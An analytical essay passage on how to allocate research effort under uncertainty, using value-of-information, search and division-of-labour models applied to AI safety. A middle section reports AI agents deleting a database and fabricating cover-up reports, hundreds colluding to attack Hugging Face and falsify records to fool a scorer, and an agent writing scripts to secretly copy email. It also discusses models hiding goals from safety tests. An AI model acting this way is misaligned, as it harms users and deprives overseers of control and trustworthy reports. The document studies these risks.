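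Cotton-Barratt also thought in 2015 that researchers might neglect the possibility of AI arriving early because they feared looking foolish. A person who spends twenty years preparing for something with a 1 percent probability will most likely seem to have wasted them, even if her decision was right. This fear discourages such work much less when many experts expect AI to arrive early, and it may now discourage people from starting projects that will be useful only if AI arrives late.

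## Testing a hypothesis before committing to it

The calculations so far apply to people who commit their effort using only the evidence they already have. Often they can use a little of that effort to learn more before deciding what to do with the rest. An unlikely hypothesis may then deserve a quick test even if it doesn't deserve a research programme. However, some tests are not worth running even when they take little effort and are fairly accurate.

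### The value of perfect information

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning something rather than before. A test that is always right provides perfect information, so its value is an upper limit on the value of any test of the same hypothesis.

In the basic payoff matrix, working on H is better than the alternative by b if H is true and worse by c if H is false. A person who will learn the truth before she chooses works on H only if it is true, so she can expect p × b. If she has to choose now, she can expect p × b − (1 − p) × c from working on H and zero from the alternative. The expected value of perfect information is therefore

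p × b − max(0, p × b − (1 − p) × c).

Below the break-even probability, this equals p × b, because without the test she would ignore H and miss the gain if it is true. Above the break-even probability, it equals (1 − p) × c, because without the test she would work on H and waste the effort if it is false. The table uses b = 100 and c = 1.

| Credence in H | Best choice without a test | Value of perfect information |
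|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Do something else | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | Do something else | 0.50 |
| 0.99% (break-even) | Either | 0.99 |
| 5% | Work on H | 0.95 |
| 50% | Work on H | 0.50 |

A test is most valuable at the break-even probability, and even there it is worth slightly less than c. If working on H takes little effort, doing the work can take less effort than finding out whether it is necessary. Testing is more valuable when acting on H has serious drawbacks, such as delaying a useful technology by years.

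In the three-hypothesis example, a group that knew which hypothesis was true could expect 0.7 + 1 + 2 = 3.7, compared with 2 from working on C immediately. Perfect information is therefore worth 1.7 units, almost as much as the best plan without it. If the value of the group's work is proportional to the time it spends, it could use up to 46 percent of its year, or about five and a half months, on a test that identified the true hypothesis and still do as well as starting on C immediately.

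### Imperfect tests

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test gives a warning with probability d if H is true and with probability a if H is false. A warning multiplies the odds of H by d/a, and an all-clear multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − a). Someone who works on H only after a warning can expect

p × d × b − (1 − p) × a × c.

The expected value of imperfect information is how much her expected value with the test exceeds the best she can do without it. If the test doesn't raise her expected value, it is worth nothing to her.

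Suppose a test gives a warning 80 percent of the time if H is true and 10 percent of the time if H is false, with b = 100 and c = 1 as before. A person with a credence of 5 percent can expect 4.05 units from working on H without any test. If she works on H only after a warning, she can expect 3.91. An all-clear would lower her credence to about 1.2 percent, which is still above the break-even probability, so she should work on H whatever the result. The test could change her decision only if it gave a warning at least 83 percent of the time when H is true.

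The same test is worth 0.30 units to someone with a credence of 0.5 percent. She would otherwise ignore H, but a warning would raise her credence to almost 4 percent and change her mind. The sceptic here has a better reason to run the test than the person who already takes the danger seriously.

### Peirce's economy of research

The American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) was an early advocate of choosing research by its costs and benefits. In *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, Wible (1994) describes Peirce's 1879 "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" as an economic model for choosing scientific projects. Wible thinks the note may have been the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

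The model relies on the principle of equal marginal returns, which Peirce also applies in *Economy of Research*. He adds that if one kind of knowledge can replace another, each deserves less investigation, although the total increases. If two kinds are useful only in combination, researchers should keep investigating until the less profitable one yields little or nothing. For example, two ways of detecting the same fault in a machine can replace each other, but a way of detecting the fault may be useless without a way of repairing it.

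Peirce also applied the idea to choosing which hypothesis to test. Scientists can think of far more hypotheses than they have the resources to check. *Reflections on Peirce's Concepts of Testability and The Economy of Research* (2022) quotes his measures of how testable a hypothesis is: "money, time, energy, thought". He held that if a hypothesis takes few resources to test, that is a reason to examine it early, even if it is improbable, because ruling it out lets scientists move on to the others.

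Suppose a laboratory instrument gives wrong readings. There is a 60 percent chance that the cause is a worn part, which takes 30 days to check, and a 10 percent chance that it is a wrong setting, which takes one day. If the technician checks the part first, she will spend an average of 30 + 0.4 × 1 = 30.4 days finding the cause or ruling out both. If she checks the setting first, the average is 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 days. When every test is conclusive and only one explanation can be true, she should start with the explanation that has the highest probability per day of testing, which here is the setting, even though it is only one-sixth as likely as the part.

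The resources a test takes also depend on how much evidence people require before they accept or reject a hypothesis. *On “The Economy of Research”* (2018) includes this point in its account of Peirce. For a dangerous hypothesis, meeting that requirement can take a large share of the resources. The person with a credence of 5 percent needed a test that caught 83 percent of true cases before an all-clear could change her decision, and a quick check may not catch that many.

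### Weitzman's rule

Probability of success per unit of cost is a good guide when every success is worth the same. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Martin Weitzman (1979) found a rule for projects whose payoffs differ. He imagines a research department with several ways to make a product more cheaply. Developing a method costs k, and the department learns the method's payoff, x, only afterward. It can stop at any time, and it will use only the best method it has found. Safety researchers are in a similar position when they have several ideas for solving the same problem and developers will adopt only one.

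Each project has a reservation value z, the number at which its cost equals the expected excess of its payoff over z:

k = E[max(x − z, 0)].

Each project's z is the guaranteed payoff that would leave a person indifferent between keeping it and spending k to see whether the project offers something better. Weitzman proved that she should next test the project with the highest z, and stop when the best payoff she has found is higher than the z of every untested project. Since each z depends only on the project itself, she can rank a hundred projects without comparing every order in which she might test them.

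Weitzman illustrates the rule with two projects. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) uses the version here, which leaves out the time the research takes.

| | Cost | Payoff | Payoff minus cost, on average | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 15 | 100 or 55, equally likely | 62.5 | 70 |
| Project 2 | 20 | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 28 | 140 |

For Project 1, only the payoff of 100 exceeds z, so 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z) and z is 70. For Project 2, 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z) and z is 140. The rule puts Project 2 first because its z is higher, even though Project 1 is cheaper, has the higher average payoff and never fails completely.

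Suppose the department starts with Project 2. If it succeeds, the department stops with 240. Otherwise it develops Project 1, which is worth 62.5 on average. The whole plan is worth

−20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78.

Now suppose it starts with Project 1. Even a payoff of 100 is below Project 2's reservation value, so the department should go on to Project 2 whatever it finds. Continuing is worth 108 after a payoff of 100 and 72 after a payoff of 55, so this plan is worth

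−15 + 0.5 × 108 + 0.5 × 72 = 75.

The difference of 3 units is the saving from sometimes skipping Project 1. If the department starts with Project 1, it always pays for both projects. If it starts with Project 2, it has a 20 percent chance of succeeding and not having to spend 15 units on Project 1.

An early test is useful only if it can end the search, so payoffs below z don't affect the order of testing. If Project 1's worse payoff were 0 instead of 55, its average value would fall by 27.5, but z would still be 70. For a project that pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing, z is the expected net gain divided by the probability of success, (pR − k)/p. If two projects have the same expected net gain, the department should first try the one less likely to succeed.

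#### Research in stages

The advantage of a long shot grows if the department can abandon it partway. Suppose a pilot study costing 4 would rule out Project 2 half the time, and the department would spend the other 16 only if the project passed. If it passed, its chance of success would be 40 percent. The reservation value then rises from 140 to 180, and the best plan is worth 86 instead of 78, because the department saves 16 half the time. Beyhaghi and Cai report a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that Weitzman's rule still works for projects in stages. The department recalculates z after each stage and continues with whichever project has the highest z.

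Sometimes people can use a method without testing it. If the 15 units for Project 1 covered only a test, the department should try Project 2 first and, if it failed, adopt Project 1 untested. The test could not change that decision, because Project 1 returns at least 55. This plan is worth 90. If Project 1 might instead cause a disaster, the test could change the decision and might be well worth 15. With more projects and the option of skipping tests, the best plan can become very hard to compute.

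### Bandit problems and the Gittins index

Weitzman's department collects nothing until it stops searching, but many research programmes produce useful results along the way while the researchers learn whether to continue. Mathematicians model such cases as bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces several machines that pay out at unknown rates, and each pull may win her money and gives her information about that machine.

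John Gittins showed in the 1970s that if the machines are independent and later payoffs count for steadily less, she can calculate a number for each machine separately and always play the one with the highest. The number, called the Gittins index, is the guaranteed payment per round that would make her indifferent between taking it and playing the machine with the option to switch to the payment later. Weitzman's z is a special case. Heckman (2021), in *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning*, treats an even simpler case, a job search in which every offer comes from the same known distribution and the searcher only has to decide when to stop.

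Suppose a new machine pays 1 in every round with probability p and otherwise never pays anything. One pull reveals which kind it is. If a payoff in the next round is worth β times the same payoff now, its index is

p/(1 − β(1 − p)).

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the index is 0.53. The gambler should try this machine, whose first pull has an expected payoff of only 0.1, before one that is certain to pay 0.5 per round. If it fails, she loses one round, and if it works, she can play it forever. With β = 0.5, the index falls to 0.18 because later rounds are worth less, so she should choose the certain 0.5 instead. Similarly, a promising but unproven line of research deserves more attention from people who have time to use the results.

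### Where testing first goes wrong

Results sometimes come too late to use. If the department had time for only one project, it should choose Project 1, which is worth 62.5, over Project 2, which is worth 28. Even a modest delay can change which project should go first. In Weitzman's original example, Project 1 takes one period, Project 2 takes two, and the interest rate is 10 percent per period. Starting with Project 2 is worth 56.3 and starting with Project 1 is worth 55.9. At 11 percent, starting with Project 1 is worth more. People who expect transformative AI within a few years therefore have less reason to begin with a slow long shot than people who expect it in decades.

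Weitzman lists other limits. The rule assumes that the projects are independent, that the department tries them one at a time, and that it can't collect part of a reward before the search ends. If one project's result is evidence about several others, he thinks that project should probably come earlier. A whole field can also test several ideas at once, so getting the order wrong matters less.

Testing is harder when the dangerous case looks the same as the harmless one until the damage is irreversible. Hypothesis C in the three-hypothesis example is that faults appear only when correction is no longer possible. If C is true, ordinary tests find no faults beforehand, just as they would if there were none. The test then has d = a, so neither result changes the odds. Waiting for a clearer sign doesn't help, because the first clear sign is the disaster. Researchers have to test something else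 that C implies, such as whether a system behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching.

A null result (a failure to find the danger) can also be very weak evidence that the danger is absent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. By METR's (2026) summary, Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with what its developers want, and separately claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The strength of the null result as evidence depends on that second claim. Suppose a person starts with a 5 percent credence that the model has dangerous goals, and the assessment never raises a false alarm. If a model with such goals had a 5 percent chance of passing, a pass would lower her credence to 0.26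 percent. If it had an 80 percent chance, her credence would fall only to 4 percent.

According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the news site Axios reported that some unreleased models had given misleading explanations during safety tests. Axios relied on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't tell how often this happened, but the report is a reason to give less weight to reassuring results from such models.

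### Unauthorized actions by AI agents, 2025–2026

AI agents carry out tasks on computers over many steps without a person directing each one. Safety researchers had long suspected that capable agents would knowingly break rules to complete a task. TechTarget's *News brief* describes one early case from a coding event run by the software company Replit, in which an agent deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives and companies, then fabricated reports to cover it up.

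Many more cases followed, so the first is less likely to have been a freak malfunction. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and most of the others in documents that AI companies had published, so the list is weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

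In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had set up a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although they recognized that this was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged that their models entered real systems without permission, and that the three companies blamed misconfigured tests.

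Capable agents have now knowingly crossed security boundaries to complete a task, which was previously only a hypothesis. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes this as a change from "obviously about to happen" to "has actually happened". Another demonstration would add little, because the value of perfect information is close to zero when a credence is close to 1. It is still useful to measure how often agents do this and what stops them.

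#### How far other credences should move

The incident is weaker evidence about larger dangers. Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026) gives one reason to worry more and two to worry less. The attack came sooner and was more dramatic than expected, but cyber-defences that the post considers inferior seem to have coped, and as far as anyone can tell nobody was harmed. The post calls the net effect indeterminate. The absence of harm is weak reassurance about hypothesis C, since C also predicts that early incidents will do no lasting damage.

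Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, became much more worried. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she says she had expected a few agents trying to steal answers but found hundreds cooperating on long projects, some risking failure at their own tasks to help the group. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, this feels to her more than halfway to an AI takeover. She also expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She has strong evidence for the size of the change, but nobody knows how to measure progress toward a takeover, as "halfway" assumes we can.

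How much a person should update depends on what she expected. A good Bayesian revises her credences by the rules of probability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if she now thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, she probably shouldn't be able to predict that the next impressive AI system will make her much more worried. Her present credence must equal the average of her possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is, so if she is sure that the next incident will make her more worried, she should be more worried already. With the imperfect test described above, a person with a credence of 5 percent has a 13.5 percent chance of seeing a warning, which would raise her credence to about 30 percent, and an 86.5 percent chance of an all-clear, which would lower it to 1.2 percent. The weighted average is 5 percent. She can predict that her credence will probably fall, but the small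 chance of a large rise balances the likely small fall.

It isn't even clear which of the three hypotheses the incident supports. If agents will break through barriers to complete a test, more capable ones might do so where nobody can stop them, which supports C. But people discovered this attack and could respond, which fits C less well than it fits B, the hypothesis that faults appear once a system is in use. If the incident doubles the odds of C, the expected value of working on C rises from 2 to 3.8, but if it halves them, working on C is only as valuable as working on B.

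#### What the incidents left untested

None of this shows that AI agents seek power for its own sake or over the long term. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months before the attack, says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full investigation reports that the agents in the July attack rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They worked hard to falsify records, but mainly to fool the scorer.

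That finding comes from about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Greenblatt adds that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May and that the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after the period studied. The investigators may therefore have missed agents with longer-term aims.

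A later case is closer to deception of people but harder to interpret. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects the behavior was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but isn't certain.

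Companies have also been slow to find and report incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then discovered in August that it had missed a fourth from January. The search had relied on an AI agent. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) cites a security company's count of 59 public incidents, with a median of 70 days between the first harmful action and its disclosure. Seventy days is more than a third of the six months in which Cotra expects agents to become capable of a lasting hidden operation.

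The most useful tests now are those whose results could still change what researchers work on. One would check whether agents try to mislead human investigators when the task rewards it. Another would check whether a model reports misconduct by copies of itself. If a model admitted to misleading investigators or refused to report misconduct, that would be strong evidence of a problem, but good behaviour is reassuring only if the model could not tell that it was being tested.

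## When many researchers choose at once

A research field has no central planner who could move people between hypotheses until the marginal returns were equal. Researchers choose their own projects, and many read the same evidence and reason about it in the same way. If each one correctly identifies the most promising project, they may all end up working on it.

### Kitcher's two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates the problem with an invented community of chemists who want to learn the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that crystallography is more likely to succeed, so they all use it. But in the story only model-building can work, so they never find the answer.

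In Kitcher's model, N researchers choose between two methods. Each method has a success function, P(n), the probability that it yields the answer if n people use it. This probability is zero when nobody uses the method, rises with each extra person, and levels off at a ceiling p. One form he considers has the same curve as the wartime theory of search:

P(n) = p(1 − exp(−kn)).

Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can succeed, so the field's chance of success is the sum of the two probabilities. The assumption suits rival hypotheses about a danger, because only one of them can be true. The sum is largest when the number of people using the first method is

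n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k).

Suppose there are 20 chemists, the ceilings are 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building, and k is 0.2.

| How the chemists choose | Crystallography | Model-building | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the likelier method | 20 | 0 | 58.9% |
| A planner divides them | 12 | 8 | 78.5% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 15 | 5 | 76.0% |

When all 20 chemists use crystallography, the last one adds only about a quarter of a percentage point, while the first model-builder would add 5.4 points. But if there are four chemists or fewer, all of them should use crystallography.

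A chemist can work on a method without believing it is the better one. Kitcher's historical example is continental drift, which seemed physically impossible in the 1920s and 1930s. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks science was better off for it.

He also derives a condition for dividing a field between two rival theories. Let q₁ and q₂ be the credences in them, with q₁ slightly larger. If everyone works on one theory, the result is worth u₁ if it is true and −u₁ if it is false. If the field divides and settles the question, the result is worth u₂, which is less than u₁. Dividing is better when

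p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁,

where p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems once enough people work on it. With credences of 0.55 and 0.45, and u₂ half of u₁, p only has to exceed 0.2.

### Rewards for being first

Selfish chemists may do better than high-minded ones. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Each chemist's chance is then P(n)/n, the method's chance of success divided by the number of chemists using it. If all 20 use crystallography, each has a 2.9 percent chance. One who switches to model-building raises her chance to 5.4 percent, and others follow her until 15 use crystallography and 5 build models. Nobody can then gain by switching, and the field's chance of success is only 2.5 percentage points below the maximum.

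The prize works less well if a method needs a critical mass of people. In Kitcher's other success function, a method's chance of success rises slowly at first as people join, then faster, and then levels off. Suppose each method reaches its ceiling with six chemists. When everyone uses crystallography, each has a 3 percent chance of the prize. A chemist who switches methods alone lowers her chance to 2.2 percent, but if two switch together, each of them has a 3.9 percent chance. Others would then join them, and the field's chance of success would rise from 60 to 90 percent. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory director, who can move several people at once.

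Scientists compete to be first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argues that the priority rule, which gives the first discoverer all the credit, is an especially good way of allocating researchers in some situations. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, explain that he compares it with a scheme he calls Marge, which rewards each scientist according to how much she raises her project's probability of success. In the example above, Marge would produce the planner's division of 12 to 8. The priority rule sends more people to the project with the higher ceiling than Marge does.

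That can be an advantage when several projects might succeed but society needs only one success. If the two methods could succeed independently and a second success added nothing, the best division in the example would be 13 to 7. But Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, considers several ways the priority rule might also leave far too many researchers on one programme.

#### Prizes and dangers

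Prizes of equal size reward people for being right, regardless of the stakes. In a large field where every group is close to its ceiling, prize-seekers would split among hypotheses A, B and C in proportion to credence, or 70, 25 and 5 percent. If the prizes were proportional to the stakes of 1, 4 and 40, the shares would be 19, 27 and 54 percent, which is also the best division under logarithmic returns.

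This match depends on the shape of the success functions. *Mechanisms for misallocating scientific credit* models researchers who choose among projects of varying importance and difficulty. If credit is proportional to a project's importance and split equally among those who succeed, the researchers' choices are generally not the best for society. Giving certain projects more or less credit than their importance warrants can lead to better choices.

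Safety research is also hard to reward because, if work on C prevents a disaster, people may never learn that the disaster would have happened. Kitcher, by contrast, assumes that everyone can recognize a correct answer, so there is always a winner to reward. A funder can pay for work on C in advance, but then it is rewarding an estimate, and the credit goes to whoever made a convincing case.

### What happens when nobody can see the others

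Prize-seekers avoid crowding only if they know what everyone else is doing. To test how much this matters, Muldoon and Weisberg placed 500 simulated scientists at random points on a 35-by-35 grid that wraps around at the edges. Distance on the grid represents how easily people communicate. Under the Marge scheme, the scientists chose between an easy and a hard project with the same payoff and the same maximum probability of success. With full information, most scientists took the hard project, as they should have.

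Muldoon and Weisberg then reduced the distance at which a scientist could see others' choices. The full range was about 24 units. At 12 units or fewer, most scientists chose the easy project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the hard one. A scientist who can see only a few others underestimates how many people are already on the easy project and so overestimates how much she would add to it.

Disagreement about difficulty also caused mistakes, though smaller ones. In another set of runs, all the scientists could see each other, but their estimates of each project's easiness varied around the true value. When the spread was as large as the hard project's true easiness, 7 percent of the scientists were on the wrong project. With 500 scientists, too many chose the easy project, while with 50, too many chose the hard one.

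Expected-value arguments about danger can likewise become a bad guide once many people accept them, even if they were correct for the first few. If every member of a field calculates that working on C has the highest expected value, and they all act on this without seeing each other's choices, they all choose C. With the exponential curve used earlier (c = 10), the loss is modest when the field has 20 units of effort. With 100 units, it is 44 percent of the possible value, because the work on C is nearly finished and nobody has started on the others.

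The 20 chemists could avoid most of the loss by choosing at random. If each independently chose crystallography with a probability of 60 percent, the field's expected chance of success would be 77.3 percent, slightly below the planner's 78.5 percent. Few people choose careers at random, but differences in skills and interests have a similar effect, provided that they don't all favor the same option.

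### Simulated explorers

In Kitcher's model, scientists already know which projects are available. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) instead simulated scientists who have to find the good projects. Each of 10,201 squares on a grid represents an approach to a topic, and its height represents how significant the resulting discoveries would be. Most of the grid is flat, but it has two hills. The scientists begin on the flat part and know only about squares that they or others have visited.

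Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. "Controls" climb when they can and ignore everyone else. "Followers" move to nearby squares that others have already found to be better. "Mavericks" look for better squares too, but prefer ones that nobody has visited.

Ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, taking a median of 2,553 steps in those runs. Ten followers never found both, and 200 followers found both in only 12 percent of runs. After 1,000 steps, 400 followers had explored 17 percent of the hills, while 400 controls had explored 24 percent after 500 steps and 69 percent after 10,000. Followers who started far from a hill mostly circled over ground they had already covered. Mavericks did far better than either group, and adding some to a population of followers made the followers more productive.

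The result seems to support having some people work on unpopular ideas. However, moves on the grid carry no penalty, so a maverick loses nothing by exploring a useless approach, while a real researcher might lose years. Highly significant squares also keep their full value no matter how many people visit them.

Later authors questioned the result. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, argue that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown an advantage from dividing labor. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objects that Weisberg and Muldoon's model favors a field made up only of mavericks, which she attributes to implausible modeling choices. In her own version, a mixture of people who explore new areas and people who develop known ones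 helps, with one restriction. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, finds a benefit from diversity only when the problems are hard enough. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the original results in another programming language, but also found that small changes to the scientists' rules could make an important difference.

#### Sharing results too quickly

A field can also lose diversity because its members share information well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* describes a family of models, introduced by Kevin Zollman, that treat science as a bandit problem. In these models, each scientist always tests the theory she currently thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of her neighbors in a network.

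Suppose two treatments are available and early trials of the better one go badly by chance. If every doctor sees those trials, they may all switch to the worse treatment, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Doctors who hear about the bad results late would keep testing the better treatment and may discover that it works. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) finds that either limited information or scientists with extreme initial beliefs can keep a field divided long enough to find the better treatment. With both, the field stays divided indefinitely instead of settling on it.

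*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) finds that the claimed advantage of fewer connections holds only in a narrow range of cases, mainly when the problem is hard to learn about. For most problems, sharing results does more good than harm. These models therefore give a funder a reason to keep several lines of research going for a while, but no good reason to stop researchers from talking to each other.

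It is also unclear how a funder could produce the right mix of researchers. *The credit incentive to be a maverick* argues that using credit to steer scientists toward a desired mix of mavericks and followers is harder than it seems, even in theory.

### Funders who choose second

Someone who can see what others have chosen has an advantage. Suppose 15 chemists have all taken up crystallography, and a funder can hire five more. The five would raise the field's chance of success by 1.9 percentage points if they worked on crystallography and by 19 points if they worked on model-building. The funder should choose based only on what the field is missing, regardless of which method is better overall.

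One funder can also cancel the effect of another's grant. Suppose a large foundation wants research on C to receive $10 million in total. If a small donor gives $1 million, the foundation may reduce its own grant to $9 million and spend the other $1 million on its next choice. C gains nothing, and the donor has in effect paid for the foundation's next choice. This may be nearly as good if the two share goals. Otherwise, the donor should look for projects the foundation would never support.

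Waiting has its own risk. If two funders both want work on C but each would prefer the other to pay, both may wait until it is too late. They can avoid this by announcing their plans, or by agreeing how to split the cost before either begins.

### The incentive to overstate stakes

A funder that allocates money by expected value needs estimates, and the people who know most about a danger are often those who want money to study it. It is safer for them to exaggerate the stake than the probability, because the probability may be open to some checking, while the stake concerns an event that has never happened.

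Suppose a funder divides its budget in proportion to the stated expected stakes of 0.7, 1 and 2. If C's advocates double their figure, C's share rises from 54 to 70 percent. If A's and B's advocates then double theirs too, all three shares return to their original values. Whatever the others do, each group gains by exaggerating, so groups that report honestly lose money to those that don't.

The harm to the field depends on how much researchers exaggerate. Under logarithmic returns, doubling one stake does little damage, but multiplying C's stake by ten gives it 92 percent of the money and wastes about 41 percent of the budget. Discounting every claim by the same factor doesn't help, because that leaves the shares unchanged. It would be better for the funder to set one value for each kind of outcome, such as human extinction, and ask applicants to argue only about how their work would change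 its probability. Applicants could still inflate that figure, but the funder could later compare some of their intermediate predictions with what happened.

People who think a danger is especially serious are more likely to choose to work on it, so even sincere researchers will tend to rate their field's importance higher than outsiders would.

### The unilateralist's curse

Crowding happens when everyone acts on the same argument. A different problem arises when it takes only one person to act. Suppose ten laboratories are each considering whether to publish a method that could help either defenders or attackers. Publication would in fact do more harm than good. Each laboratory judges the matter independently and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publication is worthwhile. The chance that at least one publishes is

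1 − 0.9^10 = 65 percent.

With 20 laboratories it is 88 percent. The most optimistic laboratory in effect makes the decision, even if all of them are careful and well-meaning. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. It also works in reverse. If any one laboratory could block a useful publication, the most pessimistic one would decide.

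If the laboratories agreed to publish only when a majority was in favor, and their errors were independent, the chance of a mistaken publication would fall to about 1 in 7,000. If they all rely on the same flawed argument, a vote won't correct it. A laboratory that cannot arrange a vote can still ask why nobody else has published. If others could have published and didn't, that is evidence that publication is a bad idea, unless they never thought of it.

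The curse doesn't apply to most safety research, since an unnecessary study of C wastes only the time of the people who do it. It applies when the work could cause harm that everyone bears. In those cases, a larger and more varied field makes it more likely that somebody will go ahead.

### Dividing a budget between worldviews

Open Philanthropy, a large American charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, has used an approach it calls worldview diversification. A worldview here is a set of moral and empirical beliefs, such as that future generations matter enormously, or that helping people alive now should come first. The funder sets aside money for each worldview it finds plausible and tries to spend it as well as possible by that worldview's standards.

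Under a simple expected-value calculation, a funder would often give its whole budget to one worldview. Suppose the funder has 10 percent credence in a worldview on which the best grant is worth 1,000 units, and 90 percent credence in another on which the best grant is worth 1 unit. The expected values are 100 and 0.9 units, so the first worldview would get everything. But the comparison assumes that both worldviews measure value in the same units, and it may be impossible to say what that means. Diminishing returns are another reason to divide a large budget.

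If a worldview with a fixed budget runs out of good projects, the rest of its money will go to poor ones while excellent projects under another worldview go unfunded. A funder can reduce this loss by saving money in each budget for later, or by trading between budgets.

#### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic applied a similar idea to uncertainty about the facts. In March 2023 the company published a statement of its views on AI safety, which divides the possible difficulty of the problem into three ranges:

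- In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are largely sufficient to make advanced AI safe, and the main remaining risks are matters such as deliberate misuse.
- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort could prevent it.
- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so people should not build it.

Anthropic said it would spread its research across these possibilities. Better training methods matter most if the problem is easy or moderately hard. Research on understanding and testing models can improve those methods, but can also show that they don't work. The company said that if the evidence favored a pessimistic scenario, its role would be to raise the alarm so that others could help prevent the development of dangerous systems.

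Safety work can make the most difference in the intermediate scenarios, where the outcome could go either way. The plan for the pessimistic scenarios depends on finding out in time that they are true. Anthropic's 2023 statement doesn't give each scenario a probability or a share of the budget, so outsiders can't check whether how the company splits its budget matches its beliefs.

Three years later, the evidence had not settled which scenario was right. Anthropic's reassuring assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 fits the optimistic scenarios, but it is also consistent with a model that can hide its goals. The unauthorized actions by AI agents in 2025 and 2026 count against the most optimistic scenarios but are compatible with both of the others. A company that sells AI systems has a commercial reason to read ambiguous evidence as a sign that the problem is solvable, so outside review of that judgment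 is more valuable.

### How the field is actually divided

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people were working full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance and other non-technical work. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the non-technical share had risen from 25 to about 45 percent.

We can't tell from such counts alone whether the division is good. Under logarithmic returns, 600 to 500 would be the best division if expected stake times tractability were 1.2 times as high for technical work as for non-technical work. The 2022 division would have been best if that ratio were 3. Either ratio could be correct, and nobody chose either division. People also take jobs because an organization is hiring or because they already have the skills.

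Surveys of researchers provide some of the information missing from the counts. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. The ratings don't cover neglectedness, so an area can score highly on importance and tractability and still be too crowded to be a good choice for the next researcher. Because there were about twice as many areas as specialists, the survey is also better at separating broad groups of areas than at ranking areas with similar ratings.

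Combining a survey with a count by area would come closer to estimating marginal returns, but the categories would have to match the hypotheses. A study of how models represent information internally might help under A, B and C, but a method for detecting faults after release helps mainly under B. If a count puts both under "technical safety", readers can't tell from it that nobody is working on C.

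## When the estimates themselves are unreliable

The case for working on C rests on two guesses, a credence of 0.05 and a stake of 40. Errors do the most damage when a small probability is paired with a large stake. If a person's credence is 50 percent and she is wrong by 0.1 percentage points, the expected value changes by 0.2 percent. If her credence is 0.1 percent, the same error can double the expected value or reduce it to zero. She is also unlikely to notice the mistake, because the event usually won't happen whether its chance is 0.01 percent, 0.1 percent or 1 percent.

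### The chance that the argument is wrong

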